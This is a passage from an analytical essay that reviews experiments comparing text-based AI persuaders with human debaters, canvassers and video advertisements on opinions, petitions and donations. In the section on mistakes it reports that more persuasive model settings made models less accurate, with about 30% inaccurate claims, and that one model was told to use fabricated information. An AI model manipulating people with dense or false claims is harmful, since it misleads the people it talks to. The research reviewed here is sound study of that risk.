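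The advantage depended on the model. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no reliable lead over human persuaders overall or when the model argued for right answers. It led only when it argued for wrong ones, by 34.7% to 28.2%. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to face the model or a person. The model also had little room to improve on human persuaders when arguing for right answers, because people already accepted about 90% of those.

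AI's lead also shrank over the course of the quiz. Claude was about 13 points ahead of human persuaders on the first question, but its lead fell by about a point with each question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

Most of the decline came on questions where the AI argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had seen Claude argue for something they were confident was false followed its advice less afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Seeing a human persuader do the same made no measurable difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount an unreliable partner, and perhaps also grew tired of the models' repetitive rhetoric. They don't establish why people didn't discount human persuaders in the same way. One possibility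 is that the humans gave people less to object to, since they wrote about 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70.

Liu and colleagues had not committed to these exploratory analyses before seeing the data, but the results suggest caution about any finding from a single conversation. An AI that misleads people may do worse against a human rival the longer the two compete for the same listener.

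Even with money at stake, this was a weak test of human skill. The persuaders were untrained online workers, and quiz takers had little reason to defend a wrong trivia answer the way they might defend a political opinion.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 typed conversations. The first three measured opinions on British policy and used six language models from four companies. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by supplying information, which had worked best in earlier research. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

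The human persuaders fell into five classes. The random laypeople were 132 online workers chosen to resemble the British population. The selected laypeople were the best performers in a tournament the researchers held beforehand, in which 1,154 people competed in four rounds over three weeks.

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. They also chose by vote the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, and every other persuader had to argue the same ten. The coached elite debaters were 43 of the elite debaters, who returned for a second attempt after extra training.

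The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. They had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour in the experiment. Every class except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
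| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp (second study only) |

AI moved people's opinions by about 12.9 percentage points. That figure and the first four leads come from a statistical model that pools the three opinion studies, and each of those leads is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. The last lead compares the coached debaters only with AI conversations from their own study, so the difference between 4.6 and 4.1 does not measure the effect of coaching.

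Skill mattered among the humans. The debaters were almost twice as persuasive as the random laypeople, and ordinary people who won a tournament were roughly as persuasive as professional canvassers. But even the debaters, who prepared and chose their subjects, were only about two thirds as persuasive as AI.

Some individuals could be more persuasive than AI even if the average persuader is not, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two studies. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp, while AI averaged 13.9 pp in those studies. Most persuaders held only ten or twenty conversations, which makes individual estimates noisy, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average for the persuader's class. Without that correction, three of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, compared with about 16 expected by chance if every persuader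 had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the position, although this may partly be because people who already agree have less room to move. Of those who opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the class.

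In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, on the other person's values, or on open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and AI was still 6.0 percentage points ahead of them. Having lived in a body should help a persuader most in telling stories, because a person can describe something that really happened to them. Any such advantage was too small to close the gap when people wrote to strangers about these policies.

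In canvassing experiments, stories reduced prejudice and arguments alone did not. That is compatible with the result from Hackenburg and colleagues, because the canvassing experiments concerned feelings about a group of people, whereas their study asked about policies, where facts may count for more. The persuaders in their study also chose their own strategies, so the ones who told stories may have differed from the rest in other ways.

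### What coaching achieved

If AI wins because it has found better techniques, people should be able to copy them. To test this, the researchers gave the returning debaters a training tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions and review their own conversations to see how far each had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in a conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place. They trained this way for two four-hour sessions before trying again with the same policies.

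With coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained about 50% more factual claims. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have made no difference to how persuasive they were. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length.

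Eight hours is a short time to change habits formed over an average of nine years in competitive debating. Debaters who trained against AI for a year might improve more, but typing speed would still limit how much of their training they could use.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested compliance. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The results on opinions might not have carried over to compliance. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

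Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. A control group chatted about something non-political. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked with the AI gave about 21p more. The difference between the two was 14.7p (confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

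An AI with no body can persuade people to give money, at least in small amounts, and can do it better than professional canvassers who are typing. Fundraising in person is different, though. These participants decided after the conversation had ended, with no one in front of them waiting for an answer. If people often agree to requests because refusing to someone's face is awkward, as Bohns argues, the canvassers had lost one of their main advantages.

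The sums were also tiny and came out of a bonus that people had just received. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may differ for large or regular donations.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. In the three opinion studies, 2,782 people rated the same policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations.

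| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Most of the effect of both AI and human persuaders had disappeared. AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, while the humans' was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points.

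Hackenburg and colleagues argue that changes lasting this long are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a fair argument for the 1.9 pp that lasted, but a weaker one for the other 11 pp, which may have been sincere changes of opinion that wore off or may partly have been politeness.

At the follow-up, AI kept about 14% of its original effect and human persuaders about 5%, though the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's influence lasts better. One might have expected AI's effects to fade faster, because in the Elaboration Likelihood Model opinions fade sooner when people form them without thinking hard, and AI's long, fast messages probably left people less time to think of objections.

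About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a measurable effect on donations. The researchers had not planned any of this follow-up when they registered the experiments, but they analysed it with the methods they had registered.

### What typing takes away from both sides

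In the typed conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders could use a voice, a face or physical presence. The AI still moved opinions by about 12.9 percentage points and had three times the canvassers' effect on donations, which refutes the claim that a persuader without a body cannot persuade. The results also count against part of premise 4, because the human persuaders had learned from living in a body and were still less persuasive than the AI. If that experience helped them choose their words, the AI's other strengths more than made up for it.

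But these experiments do not measure what a voice, a face or a shared space would have added. The canvassers had probably learned their trade mostly in person, where they could see how people reacted and adjust. They did worse than the debaters when typing, perhaps because some of their skill depends on being there. Debaters may also just be better at arguing about policy, and these debaters had prepared for longer. The experiment cannot show whether talking to people in person would have made up the canvassers' 5.9 pp shortfall.

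Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive, or less, in speech, on video or face to face. They mention courtrooms and negotiations as places where rapport, a speaker's standing and "embodied empathy" may matter more. They leave the question to future research, but note that the results of Wittenberg and colleagues on video and of Santoro and colleagues on listening weaken the case for expecting people to do better in those settings. However, neither of those studies put the persuader and the listener in the same room, so they provide little evidence that being there in person adds only a little.

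The researchers never told participants who was typing, so the experiments also don't show what happens when people know. Some participants may have mistaken the AI for a human and trusted it as they would a person. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three quarters of the people facing GPT-4 guessed correctly that it was a machine, but GPT-4 was writing under different instructions there, and the later models may have been harder to spot.

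The chat software put the human persuaders at a disadvantage too. It blocked them from pasting in prepared text and kept them from typing until the other person had replied. The researchers set these rules chiefly to stop people from passing off AI-written text as their own, but a campaigner with a file of ready-made answers would be faster than the debaters were.

Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to take part, so the results don't show whether AI would be better than a person at getting someone to listen in the first place.

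Finally, the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens between people who already know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient, and that these messages can be unusually effective. An AI that beats a stranger might well lose to a friend. A friend who sends a text is no more visible than a chatbot, so such a loss would show the value of a shared past rather than of having a body during the exchange. The friends probably spent much of that past together in person, though.

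## Why typed conversation with AI changes minds

In a typed conversation, a persuader can influence the reader only through the words and the reader's assumptions about who wrote them. AI seems to change opinions mostly by giving a lot of specific information about the point in dispute. Good evidence supports this explanation for changes in opinion, but not for changes in behavior.

### From an objection to an answer

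Suppose a woman writes that she opposes a congestion charge because it would ruin the shops in her town centre. Within a second, a language model sends back several paragraphs, which might cover how shops' takings changed in a city with a similar charge, how many shoppers there come by bus, which delivery vans are exempt and where the money goes. Most of this is probably new to her. If she replies that her town has hardly any buses, the model answers that too. After six or seven exchanges, she has read dozens of claims that bear on her own reasons, and she thinks slightly better of the charge.

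Researchers can measure this flow of information with *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Takings rose by 2% in the first year" counts as a claim, but "everyone wants a thriving high street" does not.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes such conversations persuasive. They had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

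The model received one of eight sets of instructions at random. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values both did worse than the simple instruction. A follower of Dreyfus might say that a machine was bound to be bad at deep canvassing because it has no experiences to share. But the topic could also explain the result, since these conversations were about policy and canvassers have had their successes in reducing prejudice.

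AI tended to persuade people more under instructions that led it to make more claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten under other instructions.

The number of claims did not fully explain persuasion, though. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade someone most, and had two open models, one small and one large, send that reply. This raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points but added only about one claim per conversation. At 0.3 points a claim, that accounts for little of the gain, so the chosen replies must also have been better in some other way.

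Giving the model details about the person in advance, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 percentage points. Fitting the reply to the person may still matter, because a model that knows nothing about the woman beforehand can read her objection about the shops and answer it.

### Taking the facts away

If AI changes minds by giving people information, an AI that can't do so should persuade poorly. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned voters to chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Some AIs had no limits on how they could argue, while others had instructions to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. Voters rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100.

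| Gap in preference between people who talked with the rival AIs | AI free to use facts | AI told to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (1,530 voters in both conditions) | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland (2,118 voters, including two further conditions) | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Each gap adds together two shifts in opposite directions, so a single AI that used facts moved people by about 5 points. Without facts, three of the four AIs moved people by 2 to 2.5 points. The fourth, which supported Karol Nawrocki in Poland, had no detectable effect overall. His own supporters rated him 3.3 points lower after talking to it, although some of them may just have returned to more typical ratings after extreme first ones.

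The instruction barred the AI from giving reasons, which left it little to say about a candidate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of argument in general. In Canada, something other than a voice or a face still moved voters when the AI used no facts or arguments.

In Poland, the researchers also tried an AI that did not tailor its arguments to the voter. The gap shrank by 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that Lin's team analysed 27 rhetorical strategies the AIs used and found that supplying facts was among the best predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less persuasive.

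Other researchers explain AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories the same way. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* suggests that a human expert who could present the same facts as calmly would be equally effective, but that few people could recall so much on demand. However, people do take some account of the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics in conversation when they thought it was politically biased.

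### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the explanation in their contest between AI and elite debaters. They let the AI use facts freely but limited it to roughly the speed and message length of a human typist.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Shortfall against full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | none |
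| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4 or 5 | 4.1 pp |

The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, give or take 1.7 points. So the AI's lead over the best human persuaders depended on how many words it delivered in a given time. The slower conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 at full speed, so people didn't simply cut them short.

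Participants also rated their partners, and slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human, but it was less persuasive. Any persuasive benefit from seeming more human did not make up for giving people less to read.

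The researchers changed message length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the missing claims rather than the wait. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of objections or look at another tab. Missing claims and long waits both result from slow typing, but they have different implications for an AI that speaks, whose words reach the listener one at a time however fast it composes them.

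### What an R² of 0.89 means

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 conditions, some with AI persuaders and some with humans, by the average number of claims and the average effect on opinions. A line fitted to the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the effect (R² = 0.89). On that line, every doubling of claims predicts the same gain, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

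More claims went with more persuasion both among the human conditions (0.89) and among the AI conditions (0.90), so the overall pattern doesn't arise only because AI makes more claims and is more persuasive than people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

The 89% figure describes averages, each taken over many conversations. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, such as how stubborn they are or how much they already know, so the number of claims would almost certainly predict the outcome of a single conversation much less well.

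A close fit also doesn't show that making more claims causes more persuasion. Researchers didn't randomly assign how many claims each persuader made, and persuaders who made more may also have chosen better arguments. The experiments that changed the AI's instructions or speed are better evidence of cause, though each change altered other things as well.

Even if claims do cause the change, they might do so in several ways. Each claim might persuade readers a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. Or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, which would make the number of claims a surface feature of the kind the Elaboration Likelihood Model describes. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish these possibilities with their data.

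The coached debaters' results don't fit well with the idea that persuasion depends only on the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many. Between its slow and fast versions, the AI gained about 2.6 points per doubling of claims. At that rate, the debaters should have done 3 or 4 points worse than the slowed-down AI, but they tied with it.

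The debaters may have been more persuasive per claim. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI (confidence interval −0.1 to 3.0). When they also excluded the slowed-down AI, humans were 0.9 points behind. Either difference could be due to chance. If people do have an advantage per claim, it might come from a lifetime in a body or from nine years of competitive debating.

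### More claims, more mistakes

AI's claims did not have to be true to be associated with a change of opinion. In the contest with the debaters, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims (R² = 0.89), though with 13 conditions this gap is not firm evidence on its own. Participants also seemed unable to spot errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

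In the *Levers* experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate overall. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the models were told to use information, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the two studies that tested it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 pp, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

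False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Levers* study and the election study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

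Someone who repeats a wrong figure in good faith gives no sign that it's wrong, so seeing their face wouldn't help a listener much. Checking the figure would help more.

### When conversation adds little to a message

The *Levers* study also compared talking with an AI to reading a 200-word persuasive message from it. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its message (roughly 10.1 points against 7.2), and conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive (roughly 10.5 against 6.9). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

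A conversation of several turns can hold far more information than 200 words, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of live exchange from the effect of extra reading. To do that, researchers would have to give some people a fixed text with as many relevant claims as the conversation. If the conversation were still more persuasive, that would at least show that people respond to being answered, even by a machine. It would also seem to support De Jaegher and Di Paolo, who think that live exchange matters.

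Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer to holding the content constant and found little benefit from dialogue. GPT-4 tried to shift 3,681 Americans away from their existing views, either on immigration or on how far teachers should bring their own social and political views into the classroom. The researchers expected its four methods to work progressively better, in this order:

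- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions and helped people find their own reasons to reconsider

Most of the methods moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor dialogue clearly outperformed the generic message. The motivational interview often did worst and had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration.

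Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points. They can therefore rule out a large benefit, but not the 41% proportional gain in the *Levers* study, which would add only about 1.2 points to an effect of 3 points. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most.

Their results fit the information account better than they first appear to. An analysis of the texts found that the model made much the same core arguments whichever method it used, so the dialogue gave people few new ones. The motivational interview offered no new information. If conversation persuades people mainly by giving them more relevant facts, a short conversation that repeats a message's arguments should add little, and one that supplies no facts should do badly.

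The same pattern weakens premise 2 of the embodiment argument, that people are moved by live encounters between autonomous agents. Such encounters should be best suited to listening patiently and drawing out someone's own reasons, yet GPT-4 persuaded few people that way. A defender of the premise can reply that no one was really listening. Argyle and colleagues also caution that meeting face to face might add social pressures that a chat lacks, and that knowing someone's background may help only when a human persuader uses it to form a bond.

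The persuasive effect of typed conversation also depends on people continuing to read. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. An AI that persuades by saying a lot needs more of people's attention than a canvasser who needs only a minute on the doorstep.

### Signing is not the same as agreeing

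Getting people to act seems to work differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. Across two experiments, 14,779 people took part in conversations that lasted about seven minutes.

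Talking with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with chatting about something neutral. But how much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly related to how much it increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

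These correlations rest on very few points, so the true value could be above 0.5 across the 15 combinations and nearly 0.8 across the eight strategies. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any link harder to detect. A direct comparison of instructions gives firmer evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the petition's subject raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for other instructions.

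In the second experiment, information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for winning signatures:

| Strategy | Gain in signatures |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined, with the AI free to choose among them | 23.7 points |
| Getting people to plan when, where and how they will act | 21.2 points |
| Leading people from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
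| Giving information about the issue | 16.2 points |

Facts still persuaded many people to sign, but they gave the AI no advantage over the other approaches. The most and least effective approaches were 7.5 points apart, and no single technique seems to have been essential.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading and mobilising are separate tasks. In exploratory analyses, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it won extra signatures mainly from people who did. Someone who already wants voting reform needs to be asked to sign and given a reason not to put it off, rather than told another fact about it.

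Lin and colleagues found something similar before the 2024 American presidential election. An AI that praised the candidate people already favoured raised their stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points among Donald Trump's supporters and 2.4 among Kamala Harris's. The AI changed which candidate people preferred mostly when they had supported the opposing candidate. In Canada, however, there was no clear overall gain in people's stated likelihood of voting.

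The charity experiment with professional canvassers is also weak evidence that the AI persuaded people with more than information. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve. Yet when participants rated their partners on seven persuasive techniques, it outscored the canvassers most on helping people make a concrete plan (by 15 points out of 100) and on moving them from small commitments to larger ones (by 12.6 points). The researchers acknowledge that people who had just been generous may have rated everything about their partner highly.

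If people change their opinions about a policy because they learn things, a persuader needs a way to deliver information but doesn't need a body. Text works very well for this, and a human with a voice and a face would still have to match the AI's supply of facts. This reasoning is weaker for prejudice towards a group, where arguments alone failed even in person, on people's doorsteps, and for claims that people can accept only on trust.

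The AI's large advantage in information may matter less when the goal is to get people to act. A person in the room can also ask someone to commit step by step, and is harder to refuse. The petition experiments did not include a human asking in person, so they don't show how much that would have added.

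## Text-only AI against canvassers, videos and advertisements

A few researchers have compared text-only AI with people who could be seen and heard, mostly in recordings. None randomly assigned participants to either a chatbot or a live canvasser at the door, the comparison that would best test the embodiment argument. Their results still narrow down how much a body could add to persuasiveness, and some also measure how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot.

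### A teacher on video against a chatbot

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025; *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, 2026), Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to persuade Americans that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing undocumented students he had taught, who did very well at school but could not afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers picked this video because it had worked well in the experiment on listening by Santoro and colleagues. Other participants exchanged text messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions based on training materials for deep canvassing. A control group watched an unrelated video.

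Everyone then rated three statements about college costs and benefits on a five-point scale. Converted to a 0 to 100 scale, the effects were:

| | Straight after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9.1 points | 5.2 points |
| Teacher on video | 8.7 points | 4.9 points |

The chatbot's lead over the video could easily be chance, since the immediate results are consistent with anything from a video lead of about 1 point to a chatbot lead of nearly 2. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no difference.

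The teacher in the video had a voice, a face and first-hand experience of the students, but only the chatbot could answer people's objections. They may have tied because these advantages cancelled out. On De Jaegher and Di Paolo's account, watching a recording isn't a social interaction.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered in-state tuition, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage, where both argued against an increase. The advertisements and the chatbot won over almost exactly the same share of people. On the full scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by about 1.5 points out of 100. Watching them also took less effort than chatting, which typically required people to type about 90 words.

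### Newer models pull ahead

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) no longer found a tie when they ran a similar comparison in August 2025 with 12,988 people and four newer models, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The figures below are increases in the share of people who agreed with the persuader, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

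| Position | Human advocate on video | Average of four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 13.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 5.9 points | 13.6 points |

Each of the four models beat the human advocate on both issues. The minimum wage comparison is weaker, because a technical fault meant people saw a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Without the adjustment, the advertisement's effect was 9.7 points, still well below the AI's.

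The models were newer, but they also wrote more. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation here, compared with 281 in the earlier experiment with advertisements. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 30- to 60-second advertisement contains 75 to 150 words. More words don't guarantee more persuasion, though, because the earlier chatbot also used more words than the advertisements and did not outperform them.

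Other results from the same research complicate the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. Telling the models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall in August, or in November with 6,157 people. In November, this instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the models suggested concrete actions and less in those where they rebutted people. Citing sources and numbers made no clear difference.

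Chen and colleagues warn that these are correlations. A model may well suggest calling a senator only when the person is already starting to agree. But the experiments on instructions were randomised, and they suggest that the information strategy works better for some models than for others. Hackenburg and colleagues told every model in their opinion studies to use that strategy, so some of their models might have beaten the debaters by more with different instructions.

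### Deep canvassing without a canvasser

Prejudice towards a group of people should be harder for AI to change than opinions about a wage law, because canvassers reduced prejudice through personal stories and AI has none.

In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a social media chatbot from the scripts that allies of transgender people had used in the original doorstep study. Software detected what someone was writing about and sent a matching message that a person had written beforehand, containing either information or another person's experience told in the third person. The chatbot also encouraged people to imagine a transgender person's point of view. The researchers used the in-person effect as their benchmark and reasoned that even a fraction of it would be worthwhile, because a chatbot costs less and can reach people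 whom canvassers can't.

The chatbot appeared to reduce prejudice, and the effect was statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the groups. However, people dropped out of the treatment and control groups at different rates, which can make a treatment look effective when it isn't. Suppose 100 people talk to the chatbot and the 20 most hostile quit, while everyone in the control group stays. The remaining 80 will look less prejudiced than the control group even if nobody's opinion has changed. Researchers can account for this by calculating the highest and lowest effects that the missing people's answers could have produced. Here that range included zero, so the chatbot may have had no effect.

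Language models, which can respond to what each person writes, have given clearer results. *Deep canvassing using AI* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,111 American adults to talk with an AI about immigration or a neutral topic. The deep canvassing conversation reduced prejudice by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. Kalla and Broockman's door-to-door canvassers reduced hostility to unauthorised immigrants by about 0.08. The AI's larger figure doesn't show that it was more persuasive than the canvassers, because the two experiments studied different people and measured them at different times.

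The later version of the paper, *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, reports that prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale after five weeks, during the 2024 election campaign. How much of the original effect remained is less clear. The earlier version reported 30 to 40%, but if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, 2.56 points would be most of the original effect.

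The best predictor of change in the transcripts was a sequence in which the AI asked about the person's own experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI then told a particular immigrant's story. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict change. People who readily admit that they lack experience may be easier to persuade anyway, so this doesn't prove that the stories caused the change. But the overall reduction in prejudice came from a randomised comparison, and it occurred even though the AI had no story of its own to tell and no visible face. That weakens the suggestion that such stories persuade people only when they can see the teller being vulnerable.

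### How much presence would have to add

No experiment shows how the debaters and canvassers who typed against AI would have done in person, but it is easy to calculate how much better they would have had to do. The bonus they needed for a tie is

bonus needed = AI's lead ÷ human effect when typing.

For example, canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points and AI led them by 5.9, so they needed 5.9 ÷ 6.9, or 86% more. The same sum for the other contests, using the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, gives:

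| Contest | Human effect when typing | AI's lead | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters, opinions | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp | 42% |
| Canvassers, opinions | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 86% |
| Canvassers, donations from a £1 bonus | 6.6p | 14.7p | 223% |

For opinions, the closest available comparison is the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which video was 2 to 3 points more persuasive than text. Adding that much would bring the coached debaters to about 12 points, still below AI's 13.8, and the canvassers to between 9 and 10, still below AI's 12.8.

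If a voice and face instead doubled every persuader's effect, as video roughly did for those weak messages, the canvassers would about match AI, and the coached debaters would reach 19 points, well ahead of it.

The fixed bonus is probably closer to the truth. A debater who moved people by 19 points would outdo even the most persuasive AI in the *Levers* study, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. The 100-point scale also limits how far people can move. Still, the debaters could win on video.

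To match the AI on donations, the canvassers would have needed to be 3.2 times as effective, raising their figure from 6.6p to 21p. Strangers who were already paying attention were 2.2 times as likely to grant a small favour when asked in person as when asked by email. A gain of that size would lift the canvassers only to about 15p. The 34-to-one gap in Roghanizad and Bohns's first study would be far more than enough, but it probably reflects unread emails more than persuasion.

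These comparisons are rough. A favour is a yes or a no, while a donation can be any amount, and some people in the donation experiment would have given money without being asked. The typing canvassers could also reply at once to whatever a person wrote, which an email can't do. The advantage of video was measured with edited clips, which can't adapt to the viewer as a canvasser at the door can.

Being present would also let people talk instead of type, which could matter more than showing their faces. The coached debaters took 110 seconds to produce a 59-word message, or about 32 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. Speaking at 150 words a minute would be more than four times as fast. If their factual claims increased in proportion, they would double twice. The slow and fast AI differed by 2.6 points per doubling, so at that rate the debaters would gain about 5 points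 and overtake AI. This is a generous estimate, because listeners need time to absorb what they hear and turns to speak. Still, a debater who won in person might have won by speaking quickly, which an AI with a voice could also do.

### The price of a conversation

All of these estimates assume that someone is already listening. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. A real campaign has to get people to start a conversation and stay in it.

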